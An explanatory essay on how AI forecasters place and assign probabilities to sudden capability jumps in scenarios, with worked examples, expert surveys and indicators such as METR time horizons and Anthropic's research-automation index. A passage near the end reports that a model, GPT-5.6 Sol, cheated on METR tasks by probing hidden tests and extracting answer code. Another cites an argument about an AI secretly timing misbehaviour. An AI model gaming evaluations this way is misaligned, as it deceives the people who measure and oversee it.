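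The remaining reason is that continuous change is easier to calculate. Modellers fit equations to past data and run them forward, which produces smooth curves. Some researchers urged the designers of the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, a set of social and economic scenarios used in climate research, to include faster-than-expected technological change, but the simulations stayed smooth. This explanation has the best outside support, because the model-based studies in van Notten's sample contained no discontinuities.

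Rothman and colleagues acknowledge that they paid little attention to business and military planners, who may consider surprises more often. The Hart-Rudman review gives some reason to doubt that national security planners did so, at least in the 1990s.

The usual way of building scenarios, combining two parameters in a grid, adds to the problem because planners who use it tend to reject surprising or paradoxical developments as inconsistent, according to a 2005 paper by Postma and Liebl that the European Environment Agency summarises. Roth et al. (2024) examined one such grid, "Four Scenarios for the Digital Transformation", and concluded that standard planning often systematically omits scenarios that could be critical. They propose a digital method that uses more factors to find the missing scenarios.

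People may well avoid discussing a scenario with a sudden jump in AI capability if it leaves them nothing useful to do beforehand. The European Environment Agency describes a similar reaction in a failed scenario exercise at a company, where senior managers avoided engaging with the scenarios because the threats were daunting and their options were bleak.

### Breaks without a sudden event

Some futures researchers use the term "hidden discontinuity" for a break that builds up from several unspectacular trends or from one long, gradual process. Planners who look only for dramatic events will miss it.

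A hypothetical ministry answers letters from the public. Between 2027 and 2030, AI drafts a slightly larger share of the letters each year, a few experienced clerks retire without being replaced, and the office stops updating its written procedures. In 2027 the staff could switch the AI off and be working by hand within a week. By 2030 they would need a year to hire and train enough people. The ministry has lost the ability to work without AI, although none of the changes would have seemed important in the year it happened.

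This would not count as a jump by AI Impacts' measure if every trend stayed on its expected path. Unlike the transatlantic flight of 1919, it would not cause a sudden change in even one record. A parameter for whether capability jumped would be set to "no" throughout.

A planner can detect the change by asking, for each year of the scenario, a question that combines the trends, such as whether the ministry could manage for a month without AI. Adding a sudden event to the scenario can also reveal it. If the government withdrew the model overnight, as the US government's order in effect did with Fable 5 in 2026, the ministry would be disrupted for a week in 2027 but for a year in 2030.

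### One jump in three classes

An invented example makes it easier to compare the four places for a jump. A planner measures AI capability on a scale that stands at 100 at the end of 2026 and has been rising by 10 points a year. Her scenarios run to the end of 2030 and fall into three classes:

- Stall: capability rises by 2 points a year.
- Continue: it rises by 10 points a year.
- Accelerate: it rises by 15 points a year.

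A jump adds 10 points overnight, equal to one year of progress on the old trend, and capability then goes on rising at the same rate as before. The jump comes early, at the start of 2028, or late, at the start of 2030, or never. Capability at the end of 2030 is then:

| Class | No jump | Early jump | Late jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | 108 | 118 | 118 |
| Continue | 140 | 150 | 150 |
| Accelerate | 160 | 170 | 170 |

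The early and late jumps lead to the same level, but people spend three years of the period with the stronger systems after an early jump, compared with one year after a late jump.

### A value of a parameter

The planner can treat the timing of the jump as a parameter with three values and combine it with the three classes, which gives nine scenarios, one for each cell of the table. These include some she might not have considered, such as a stalled field that suddenly makes as much progress as it would have made in five years at its new, slow rate.

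The main drawback is that nine scenarios are a lot to write and read, and some of them will be very similar. If the planner adds a jump in deployment that can also come early, late or never, she has 27 scenarios.

She also has to decide which rate defines "one year of progress". A ten-point jump is one year of progress at the continue class's rate, but only eight months at the accelerate class's rate. If she used each class's own rate instead, the jump would be 15 points in the accelerate class and only 2 in the stall class, where it would be barely noticeable.

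This placement fails if the jump shares a parameter with speed, as it does in the survey by Kilian and colleagues. For example, a survey might offer only three options: "slow and smooth", "moderate and smooth", and "fast and sudden". Someone who expects a ten-year takeoff with one sudden jump has to choose "slow" and leave out the jump, or choose "fast" and give the wrong duration. If 30 of 100 respondents hold this view and split evenly between those two options, each option will gain 15 supporters who don't hold the view it describes.

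Separate questions about jumps and rapid growth would let a forecaster enter a jump without also having to predict rapid growth. The model in *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* separates them this way.

### A class of its own

The planner could instead add a fourth class called "jump". This keeps the set short and makes the possibility of a jump hard to overlook. But six of the nine futures would belong to the new class, ranging from a stalled field that ends at 118 to an accelerating one that ends at 170. Knowing only that the future was in the jump class would therefore reveal very little about AI in 2030.

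A separate class works better when the jump matters more than the differences between the other classes. Without a jump, the three classes end at most 52 points apart, so a 10-point jump is a minor difference. If the jump were 100 points, even the stalled field would end at 208, well above the accelerating field without a jump. The planner could then reasonably put all the futures with a jump in one class.

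The Global Scenario Group, a project on long-term sustainability, sorted its scenarios into three separate classes in the 1990s. In "Conventional Worlds", society keeps its present basic structure. In "Barbarization", social structures and the environment deteriorate severely, and "Great Transitions" lead to flourishing new forms of civilisation. Rothman and colleagues, who include a member of the group, say only this set of scenarios gives prominence to discontinuous change in the global system. Other researchers have since used the group's classes to compare their own scenarios.

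The names "Barbarization" and "Great Transitions" are more informative than "jump" because they describe the society that follows a break. Rothman and colleagues define discontinuity more narrowly than AI Impacts does, as a significant shift in a system's structure and dynamics, and they exclude disturbances after which the system returns to its earlier path. The 10-point jump is a doubtful case by this definition, because the level stays higher but growth continues as before. A sudden advance that let AI take over most AI research would be a much better candidate for its own class.

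### A branch inside each class

The planner can also write one story for each class and split it partway through. The continue story, for example, splits at the start of 2028 into a path with a jump and a path without one. The path without a jump splits again at the start of 2030. Each class then has three endings, so the set still covers all nine futures, but the planner describes 2027 only three times.

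A branching story also shows what people know at each date. At the end of 2029, people who have not yet seen a jump can't tell whether one will come on the first day of 2030. This is easy to forget when reading a table of finished scenarios, because each scenario already either includes a jump or doesn't.

The jump can have a different cause in each class. A stalled field might recover through a new training method, while an accelerating one might jump because AI systems make a discovery themselves. Using different causes makes the scenarios more believable but harder to compare. If the jump is 10 points in one class and 40 in another, readers won't know whether a worse outcome comes from the class or from the larger jump.

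The choice of branches can also look arbitrary. The VISIONS project, which wrote scenarios for Europe under the European Commission between 1998 and 2001, included severe breaks in trends called "bifurcations", such as extreme climatic change and the failure of European integration. Van Notten and colleagues explain that the project presented these next to its three main scenarios to stimulate the imagination, and that critics found the choice somewhat arbitrary.

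A planner can reduce this problem by placing the branch at an event that already matters in the story. The Centre for Future Generations did this in its Plateau scenario, where the ending depends on the result of one very large training run. Readers can see why the scenario branches there, even if they disagree about which result is more likely.

### A wild card for every class

With the wild-card method, the planner keeps her three original scenarios and applies the same jump to each. Climate researchers have done this with the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways. Rothman and colleagues cite a study by Pedde and colleagues that linked the pathways to wild cards, including a global pandemic and a collapse of the internet. Another study estimated the effects of improbable surprises on population, the economy and energy use.

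In the AI example, the planner might test a government's plan for licensing dangerous systems. Officials will begin work when capability reaches 115, need ten months, and have to finish before capability reaches 130. The table shows how many months they have.

| Class | No jump | Early jump | Late jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | Capability never reaches 130 | Capability never reaches 130 | Capability never reaches 130 |
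| Continue | 18 | 12 | 18 |
| Accelerate | 12 | 4 | 12 |

The plan works in all three original scenarios. It fails only with an early jump in the accelerate class, when capability goes from 115 to 125 overnight and reaches 130 four months later. The officials could fix this by starting at a lower capability level, such as 105. They would then begin four months into 2027 and have a year before capability reached 130, even on this path.

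The planner has found the weakness without writing nine stories, and she can test other events the same way. But the result depends on her choice of card. The late jump makes no difference to the plan, because by 2030 capability has already passed 130 in the continue and accelerate classes. If she had tried only that card, she would have concluded a jump was harmless.

Combinations of cards cause a similar problem. Suppose she also tests an early and a late jump in deployment. Testing the four cards one at a time in three classes takes 12 tests, but none of them shows what happens if capability and deployment jump together.

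A wild card also gives the planner little information about the world after the event. In this example, capability returns to its old growth rate and everything else stays the same. Rothman and colleagues warn that after a real break in a social system, the old equations may no longer describe how it works. If the jump led every large company to change its plans, the planner would need to write a new scenario.

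Calling a jump a wild card can also mislead, because a wild card is improbable by definition. A planner who thinks a jump is as likely as not shouldn't leave it outside the main scenarios, where readers may treat it as an afterthought. Postma and Liebl suggest asking what would have to happen for an unlikely future to occur. The answer may show that the event is more likely than it seemed, and it can provide the cause for a proper branch.

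Wild cards are probably the best choice for officials who want to test a plan quickly. A separate parameter is usually better for an analyst who has to add up risks, because she needs every combination. The analyst can keep the full table of nine futures while the officials discuss the three main stories and the wild cards that cause problems for the plan.

### When a jump moves a scenario into another class

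Any of these placements can make it unclear what the classes mean. Suppose the planner sorts her scenarios by their level at the end of 2030. Below 120 counts as stall, 120 to 145 as continue, and anything higher as accelerate. A continue scenario with a jump ends at 150, so it now counts as accelerate, even though its normal rate of progress never changed.

Sorting by level puts three of the nine scenarios in the stall class, one in continue and five in accelerate. Sorting by the underlying rate puts three in each class. The sort by level also depends on the exact boundary. If the planner raised the upper line from 145 to 155, the two scenarios with a continue rate and a jump would move from accelerate back to continue.

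Van Notten and colleagues distinguish chain scenarios, which describe how a future develops, from snapshot scenarios, which describe only its final state. At the end of 2028, capability stands at 130 both in the continue scenario with an early jump and in the accelerate scenario without one, so snapshots of the two on that day would look the same. But the first path reaches 150 by the end of 2030 and the second reaches 160. If both kept their rates for another four years, they would reach 190 and 220.

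Sorting scenarios by recent growth gives a third answer. The "continue" scenario with an early jump gains 20 points in 2028 and 10 in 2029. A forecaster who looked only at the past year would move it to the "accelerate" class at the end of 2028 and back to "continue" at the end of 2029.

The right rule depends on what the classification is for. A regulator concerned with what systems can do in 2030 should sort scenarios by capability level, because a system at 150 is equally capable whether it got there steadily or overnight. A government deciding how much to invest in safety research through the 2030s should sort them by the underlying rate of progress, because the rate gives a better idea of what comes next. The Centre for Future Generations comes closer to sorting by rate when it keeps "Decentralised mayhem" in the Plateau class despite that scenario's unexpected gain in capability.

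A scenario is harder to classify when its jump also changes the rate of progress. This may be common, since Grace found that sharp changes in the rate usually coincided with a jump. Suppose the early jump in the continue scenario also raises growth from 10 to 15 points a year, so that capability reaches 165 by the end of 2030. The scenario is in the continue class in 2027 and the accelerate class from 2028, so a single label based on the underlying rate would be wrong for part of the period. The planner can record it as "continue, then accelerate" and give the date of the change. If she can use only one label, she should base it on the rate after the jump and say so, because that rate covers three of the four years and is the better guide to what happens after 2030.

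## How can jumps be given probabilities?

A planner who includes a jump in her scenarios also has to decide how likely it is. She can estimate the chance of a jump within each class of scenario, add random jumps to a trend, or let the rate of progress switch at an uncertain date. All three methods rely on numbers that nobody can yet measure well, so she also needs to know how much her answer depends on those numbers.

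### A chance for each class

The simplest method uses conditional probabilities, which give the probability of one thing if another is true. Suppose an analyst wants to know how likely AI is to reach some dangerous level of capability by 2030. She sorts futures by their underlying rate of progress into three classes, stall, continue and accelerate, and makes four estimates for each. The numbers in this example are invented.

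| Class | Probability of the class | Chance of a jump | Chance of reaching the level without a jump | Chance of reaching it with a jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| Continue | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Accelerate | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.95 |

If she ignores jumps, the overall chance is:

0.3 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.325

To include them, she first works out an average for each class. In the stall class, nine futures in ten have no jump, so the chance is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.085. The same calculation gives 0.34 for continue and 0.845 for accelerate. The overall chance is then:

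0.3 × 0.085 + 0.5 × 0.34 + 0.2 × 0.845 = 0.3645, or about 36.5 percent

Jumps therefore add only four percentage points to the probability that AI reaches the dangerous level. The accelerate class has by far the highest chance of a jump but contributes less than one of the four points, because AI would probably reach the level in that class without one. A jump occurs in 29 percent of the futures in which AI reaches the level, but is necessary in only 11 percent of them.

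The effect is much larger if the level is hard to reach without a jump. Suppose the chances without a jump are 0, 0.01 and 0.1, and the chances with one are 0.02, 0.2 and 0.5. Including jumps raises the overall chance from 2.5 to 5.9 percent, so an analyst who ignored them would miss more than half of the risk.

She can also check which estimates deserve the most work. In the original example, doubling every chance of a jump raises the total from 36.5 to 40.4 percent. Moving ten percentage points of probability from the stall class to the accelerate class instead raises it to 44 percent. She would therefore probably learn more by studying the general pace of progress than by refining her guesses about jumps.

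This method works only if the classes describe underlying rates. If she had sorted futures by their level in 2030, some would already be in a higher class because of a jump, and she would be counting that jump twice. The method also treats every jump within a class alike, although a small jump in December 2030 matters much less than a large one in 2027.

### A trend with random jumps

An analyst who cares about the number and timing of jumps can add them to a trend, usually with a Poisson process. This is a model of events that arrive one at a time, at random, and at a constant average rate. In this model, what happens in one period doesn't affect the next, so a field that has gone ten years without a jump is no more likely to have one soon than if it had one last week.

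If a measure of capability gains g points a year and jumps arrive at a rate of λ a year, the total gain after t years is:

gain = g × t + the sizes of all the jumps so far

The chance of exactly k jumps in that time is:

e^(−λt) × (λt)^k / k!

In an invented example, capability rises by 15 points a year, and 15-point jumps occur on average once every five years, or 0.2 times a year. The expected gain over three years is 45 points from the trend (15 × 3) plus 9 points from jumps (0.2 × 3 × 15), or 54 points in total. The chance of at least one jump over those three years is 1 − e^(−0.6), or about 45 percent.

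| Jumps in three years | Probability | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55 percent | 45 points |
| One | 33 percent | 60 points |
| Two | 10 percent | 75 points |
| Three or more | 2 percent | 90 points or more |

The average gain is 54 points, but none of these futures has a gain of that size. A regulator who had to be ready before capability rose by 60 points might conclude from the average that there were more than three years to prepare, although there is a 45 percent chance of reaching 60 within that time.

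An analyst using this method can easily count jumps twice, because the past trend may already include one. Suppose she got her 15 points a year from the previous five years, in which capability rose by 75 points, including a 15-point jump in one year. Without the jump, the trend was only 60 / 5 = 12 points a year. The correct forecast is 12 × 3 + 9 = 45 points, the same as extending the 15-point trend without adding jumps. But the range of outcomes is different. The most likely result, with a 55 percent chance, is that no jump comes and capability rises by only 36 points, which is below the 15-point trend.

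The constant rate is also doubtful for AI. If a new training method causes one jump, other developers will copy it and look for improvements, which may make a second jump more likely. A long period of cheap computing power or rising investment could have the same effect. The analyst can let the rate vary, but must then estimate more numbers from the same few events.

### When the rate of progress switches

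A regime-switching model uses one growth rate until some event and a different one afterwards. Suppose capability again rises by 15 points a year, but each January there is a 20 percent chance that the rate doubles permanently to 30. The expected gain is about 61 points after three years and 136 after six. In the first version of the model with jumps, the expected gain was 54 points after three years and would have been 108 after six.

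Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* includes a switch of this kind in investment. He estimated AI investment at the time at tens of billions of dollars a year, but thought systems weaker than AGI could add tens of trillions to the world economy. He therefore expected governments, technology companies and armed forces to "wake up" at some point and spend as fast as chip makers could supply them.

After the switch, spending on the largest training run grows for two reasons. Manufacturers make more chips, which Davidson expected to add 22 percent a year. The leading developer also uses a growing share of the world's chips, which adds another 75 percent. These are continuous growth rates, so a total of 97 percent multiplies spending by about 2.6 each year and doubles it in less than nine months.

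That pace can't last, because one developer can't use more than all the chips in the world. Davidson thought that a realistic maximum for one training run was about a tenth of the world's computing power, so the share could grow between tenfold and a thousandfold. Once a developer reaches that maximum, only the 22 percent growth remains, and spending takes just over three years to double. The investment boom is therefore a temporary period of faster growth between two slower ones. Ajeya Cotra's earlier forecast, which Davidson used for comparison, had spending double every two and a half years at first.

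Such a model involves a lot of guesswork. Davidson reached the estimate of 22 percent by averaging the midpoints of three plausible ranges, which he based on the growth of the chip maker TSMC, munitions production in the Second World War and the time it takes to build a chip factory. His estimate for the developer's share is even less certain, since he gives 75 percent in a summary and about 110 percent in the detailed discussion. He describes the figures as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

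A change of regime can also cause a jump. Davidson imagines one large buyer buying most of TSMC's or Nvidia's output for a year and training a system with 100 times as much computation as any before it. If that increase were enough to take AI from being able to do a fifth of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them, most of the takeoff could happen in one training run.

The probability of the "wake up" depends on how good AI already is, so a constant-rate Poisson process would be a poor way to model its timing. Davidson thought it would happen by the time AI was producing trillions of dollars of value, and probably earlier, after impressive demonstrations. An analyst could use a yearly chance that rises with capability, such as 5 percent, then 15, then 40, which gives about a 52 percent chance of a wake-up within three years (1 − 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.6). Real investors change their minds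 at different times, so a single date is a simplification.

### How forecasting models treat jumps

Davidson's model and the more recent one from the AI Futures Project both produce wide ranges of outcomes without including random jumps. Davidson explains in his summary for Open Philanthropy that AGI in his framework comes from improving and scaling up current kinds of systems, not from discovering a new approach. No run of his model can therefore include a discovery that makes today's methods obsolete.

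AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts from METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete by how long those tasks take people. The forecasters extend the trend in time horizons and adjust it for the supply of computing power and for AI's help with research. They then run the model many times with different parameter values (Monte Carlo simulation). The runs differ greatly, but they represent uncertainty about how fast a process will go, not about whether an event will interrupt it.

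Readers could mistake several of the probabilities in the results for the chance of a jump. Once AI has taken over AI research, its improving judgement about which research to pursue can be enough by itself to make each doubling of the pace of research take less time than the one before. This happens in 38 percent of runs with the forecaster Eli Lifland's parameters. In the median case, each doubling would take 20 percent longer than the one before. The 38 percent is closer to the chance of an intelligence explosion than of a jump, since even the explosive runs can be smooth.

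Lifland adjusts some of the model's results by hand. The model gives a 26 percent chance that AI goes from automating all of a leading developer's coding to superintelligence in less than a year, and he raises this to 30 percent. For less than three years, he raises it from 43 to 60 percent. His main reasons are that the model leaves out the automation of chip production and of the wider economy, and that developers might shift to research that needs less computing power. A forecaster worried about jumps could make a similar adjustment, but readers would struggle to check it unless she stated its size and her reasons separately, as Lifland does.

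Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland's colleague, asks whether the model should give new research paradigms a yearly chance of changing the slope of the trend, which would make it a regime-switching model. His own forecast depends heavily on that slope. With his other settings, the model puts fully automated coding in 2034 if time horizons grow exponentially at the longer-run rate, but in 2030 if they keep doubling about every four months, as they seemed to be doing in 2025.

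Kokotajlo leans towards thinking the faster rate is temporary. Developers had greatly increased their use of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, and could not keep increasing it at the same pace. A forecaster who is unsure which rate will hold should report both dates with their probabilities rather than the average date.

### Disaster stories for underwriters

Insurers have long used models with random jumps, because a company's losses are usually small and occasionally enormous. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose applying one to AI catastrophes. They use a Lévy process, a family of random processes whose changes in separate periods are independent and follow the same probabilities in periods of equal length. Their version has a steady trend, small continuous fluctuations and sudden losses:

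position at time t = trend × t + fluctuations − the sum of all catastrophic losses so far

Losses arrive as a Poisson process, and each has a random size. The trend is a separate term, so analysts can study catastrophes without modeling every gradual change in risk.

The difficulty is to estimate the frequency and cost of disasters that have never happened. Carpenter and colleagues suggest repeating a cycle:

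1. An agency writes a detailed story about a possible AI catastrophe.
2. Insurance underwriters estimate how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost.
3. The underwriters also update their estimates for disasters that have already happened.
4. The agency combines the estimates, publishes them with the story and begins another.

The precedent is an American government exercise on terrorism insurance. The government described to insurers a hypothetical car bomb that spread radioactive material in the centre of Atlanta, specifying the intersection, time of day and wind direction, and asked how much they would lose. Insurers could answer because they knew which buildings and workers they covered. The exercise is good evidence that underwriters can estimate the losses from an imagined disaster. It is much weaker evidence that they can estimate the disaster's probability, because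 the government didn't ask how often such bombs would go off.

The formulas show how much an analyst can underestimate expected losses by considering only past disasters. Suppose an imagined AI catastrophe has a 2 percent yearly rate and would cost $50 billion on average, so the expected loss is $1 billion a year. If an analyst who never writes such stories counts only a quarter of that risk, her estimate is $750 million a year too low. This assumes that the underwriters are right. Carpenter and colleagues allow for random errors in the underwriters' estimates, which make the result less certain but leave the average correct. They also consider that anxious narrators and underwriters may exaggerate a disaster. With no real catastrophes for comparison, an error that all the underwriters share could last many rounds.

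Specifying an exact location and time makes a loss easier to estimate, but the chance of that exact event is close to zero, so underwriters have to judge the frequency of a whole group of similar events. The groups must not overlap if the agency is going to add them up. Otherwise, a cyberattack on a power grid that also stops the trains could be counted in the totals for both energy and transport.

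Carpenter and colleagues defend the constant rate of arrival by arguing that an AI system secretly planning to misbehave would avoid giving signs of when it would act, so its actions might look random to outsiders. The exact day could be random in this way, but the chance of a catastrophe should still change as systems become more capable and more people use them. It might also fall after a first disaster if governments responded. They note that some versions of the process can include memory, and a version for AI would probably need it.

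The jumps in this model are jumps in losses, not in capability. An analyst can connect the two by giving each scenario class its own rate of catastrophe. For example, the yearly rate might be 2 percent on the trend and 6 percent after a capability jump that gave many people access to a poorly tested system.

### Slow, moderate and rapid progress

Forecasters can also ask people for probabilities directly. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of 339 experts about AI. The panel includes highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The institute also surveys superforecasters and members of the public.

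One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI improves little on the systems of 2025. In the rapid one, it can write prize-worthy novels, do years of research in days or weeks, outperform any human software engineer and develop cancer cures on its own. On average, experts gave 28 percent to slow progress and 23 percent to rapid, which leaves 49 percent for moderate. The researchers reported averages because each person's three answers had to add up to 100 percent, and medians might not.

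The meaning of the percentages is less clear. Murphy and colleagues describe 23 percent as the chance that the world will most closely resemble the rapid scenario. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes a different wording, in which the average expert expects 23 percent of the panel to choose that scenario as the closest match. The second wording is closer to the survey question, which asked what share of panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030.

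The two meanings can describe very different expectations. One forecaster might be certain that AI in 2030 will be impressive in some fields and disappointing in others, and that 23 of every 100 panelists will call this rapid. Another might think there is a 23 percent chance of progress so dramatic that the whole panel will call it rapid. Both would answer 23 percent, but only the second sees any chance of the whole panel agreeing that progress was rapid.

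The figures also aren't probabilities of a jump under either reading. The scenarios describe what AI can do in 2030, and it could get there through steady progress or in one leap. An analyst who used 28, 49 and 23 percent as her class probabilities and then added a chance of a jump would risk counting jumps twice, because the experts might already have included them. The question also asks only for the closest match, so a future with even less progress than the slow scenario would still count as slow.

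The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) describes a later survey in which the panel also forecast when the rapid scenario would arrive. An analyst can use a range of dates to estimate how the chance of its arrival changes from year to year, but the dates don't show whether progress will be smooth.

In a small pilot with the institute, METR (2025) asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters more directly about a change in speed. Participants estimated the chance that, if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027, AI progress would then become more than three times as fast. An analyst could use such an estimate in a model with regimes, as the probability of a switch under a stated condition. With only 18 participants, however, one person changing an answer from 10 to 100 percent would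 move the average by five points.

### Invented precision

Many people will object that all these numbers are made up and that calculating with them only makes guesses look scientific. This is a serious objection. The rate of one jump every five years is invented, but even if an analyst had really seen one jump in five years, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the yearly rate would run from about 0.005 to 1.1. The chance of at least one jump in the next three years could then be anywhere from 1.5 to 96 percent. Reporting only 45 percent, the chance implied by a rate of exactly one jump every five years, would hide that uncertainty.

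Carpenter and colleagues want underwriters to produce probabilities, but they also raise a deeper objection. Ordinary probability theory starts from a list of possible outcomes, and nobody can list everything that advanced AI might do. In their view, probabilities lose much of their meaning when the list is incomplete. A planner can list "a jump in capability" as an outcome, but the consequences depend on what the new system can do, and she may have no idea what that is.

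Forecasters can instead describe the possibilities without ranking them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the OECD's four classes of progress "all plausible" by 2030. This avoids false precision but doesn't help a minister with a limited budget decide which class to prepare for first. Sarma and colleagues think officials can prepare without agreeing on the odds. They would have forecasters ask how a particular policy changes the outcome, because an official who knows that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening still knows little about whether she can affect it.

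Choosing between policies still involves judging how likely a jump is, even if nobody writes the number down. Suppose a government is considering two invented plans for testing new AI systems:

| | Chance of serious harm without a jump | Chance of serious harm with a jump |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 percent | 20 percent |
| Plan B | 12 percent | 14 percent |

Plan A is two points better than plan B without a jump and six points worse with one. The plans are equally good if the chance of a jump is 25 percent. An official who chooses plan A because jumps are too speculative to estimate is therefore acting as if the chance were lower than that. She only needs to judge whether the chance is above or below 25 percent. If the evidence can't settle even that, she might reasonably choose plan B, because the most she could lose by choosing it is two points, compared with six for plan A.

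## How can forecasters tell which scenario is under way?

An indicator is something forecasters can observe, such as a benchmark score, that helps them judge which class of scenario is under way. A trigger is a value of an indicator at which someone has agreed in advance to act or reconsider a plan. An indicator is useful only if forecasters would expect different values for it in different classes, and many widely reported facts about AI don't meet this condition.

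Suppose a forecaster thinks the continue and accelerate classes are equally likely. She gives a new benchmark record next quarter a 95 percent chance if progress continues and a 99 percent chance if it accelerates. When the record comes, her probability for the accelerate class rises only from 50 to 51 percent. She would learn much more from a 20-point gain in a year on a broad capability index. If she gives that gain a 5 percent chance in the continue class and a 60 percent chance in the accelerate class, seeing it raises her probability for the accelerate class from 50 to 92 percent. A year without such a gain lowers it from 50 to 30 percent.

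### A jump or a faster rate

Jumps and rate changes are easy to confuse even with a good index. Suppose an index has been rising by 14 points a year, as the ECI has, and then jumps or starts rising at a different rate. The table shows the total gain since the change.

| Months since the change | Old trend continues | Jump of 7 points | Rate doubles permanently | Rate doubles for six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
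| 3 | 3.5 | 10.5 | 7 | 7 |
| 6 | 7 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 9 | 10.5 | 17.5 | 21 | 17.5 |
| 12 | 14 | 21 | 28 | 21 |

The jump is 3.5 points ahead of the doubled rate at three months, level with it at six months, and 7 points behind at twelve months.

Measurement error makes the early difference hard to use. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, so about two thirds of readings fall within 2 points of the truth. A measured gain of 10 points at three months is then about three times as likely after a jump as after a doubling of the rate, which is weak evidence for a jump. The evidence becomes convincing only after a year, when a measured gain of 27 points is about 80 times as likely after a lasting doubling as after a jump.

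She may not see this hint, because the index moves only when developers release models. If the leading developer releases one every six months, the first release after the change shows a 14-point gain in both cases. The next release adds 7 points after a jump and 14 after a lasting doubling. Forecasters can therefore learn more from the growth after a surprise than from its size.

The last column shows why even a year of data can mislead. For six months a temporary doubling looks the same as a permanent one, and afterwards it looks the same as a jump. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, think such "growth spurts" are likely because AI will help with some parts of model training more than others. If training consists of two equally expensive steps and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls by almost half. AI then can't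 reduce the cost much further until it can improve the other step too.

### Time horizons beyond the end of the scale

METR bases its time horizons on more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The main figure is the length of task that a model completes half the time.

The measure worked reasonably well while models were in the middle of this range. In November 2025, METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a plausible range of 75 to 350 minutes, and judged it to be on trend. By the spring of 2026, METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what its tasks could measure. That result is strong evidence against a stall, but it doesn't distinguish between the other classes, because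 models with true horizons of 20 and 100 hours would both be reported as "at least 16 hours".

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exposed another problem. METR (2026) detected more cheating from it than from any other public model it had tested with its standard software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimated horizon depends on how METR treats such attempts:

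- Count them as failures: about 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours
- Discard them: 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours
- Count them as successes: more than 270 hours

Each way of handling these attempts has a flaw. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may underestimate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the attempts leaves no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why that interval is so wide.

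The same test results fit either ordinary progress or a large jump, depending on which of the three values a forecaster uses. If horizons doubled every four months from the November estimate, the expected value seven months later would be about 9 hours. Sol would then be a month ahead of the trend by the lowest value, a year ahead by the middle one and more than a year and a half ahead by the highest. These figures are rough, since the November estimate was uncertain and METR has since revised its tasks.

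METR considers none of the three values robust. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI capability. That is a sensible way to assess the risk from one model, but a forecaster looking for a jump can't use the trend as evidence that there wasn't one, so she can rely only on the other scores.

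### How much research Claude leads

Forecasters can also try to measure AI's contribution to AI research directly, since that contribution would drive an intelligence explosion. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Anthropic's model Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic rated the work on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI has no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. "Led" means AL4, at which AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, but none had reached AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that Anthropic based the ratings on internal records, including Slack messages.

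The index measures who does the work, not how fast the work goes. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August Risk Report that AI has made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would otherwise be.

The two findings are compatible. Suppose the percentages represent shares of working time. Claude speeds up the 26 percent it leads tenfold, speeds up another 64 percent by half and leaves the remaining 10 percent unchanged. The time needed for the same research falls to:

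0.26 / 10 + 0.64 / 1.5 + 0.10 = 0.55

Research would then go about 1.8 times as fast. Even if Claude did its 26 percent instantly, research would go only 1.9 times as fast, because people would still need time for their part. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

The rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent is good evidence against a stall in the automation of research. It is weaker evidence of a jump or a rate change in capability, because steady improvement could move many tasks from AL3 to AL4 within a few months if they all need about the same reliability. More automation with less than doubled speed fits the continue class well and an early stage of the accelerate class almost as well.

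According to The Decoder, Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because it sees no flattening in the trends so far. That argument is less persuasive than the index itself, because a quantity that will level off at 100 can look exponential for a long time. If it and a true exponential both start at 1 and initially grow at the same rate, it will have reached about 7.5 when the exponential reaches 8. Few measurements of AI are precise enough to detect that difference.

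Forecasters also need to check the estimate of speed. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a response to Anthropic's February Risk Report, METR cites its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys of this kind. METR also objects that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI research could accelerate substantially before AI can do all of it. A forecaster who waits for AL5 could therefore miss this earlier acceleration.

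### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI's help with research is strong enough to keep progress accelerating without more staff or computing power. Their answer depends on three quantities:

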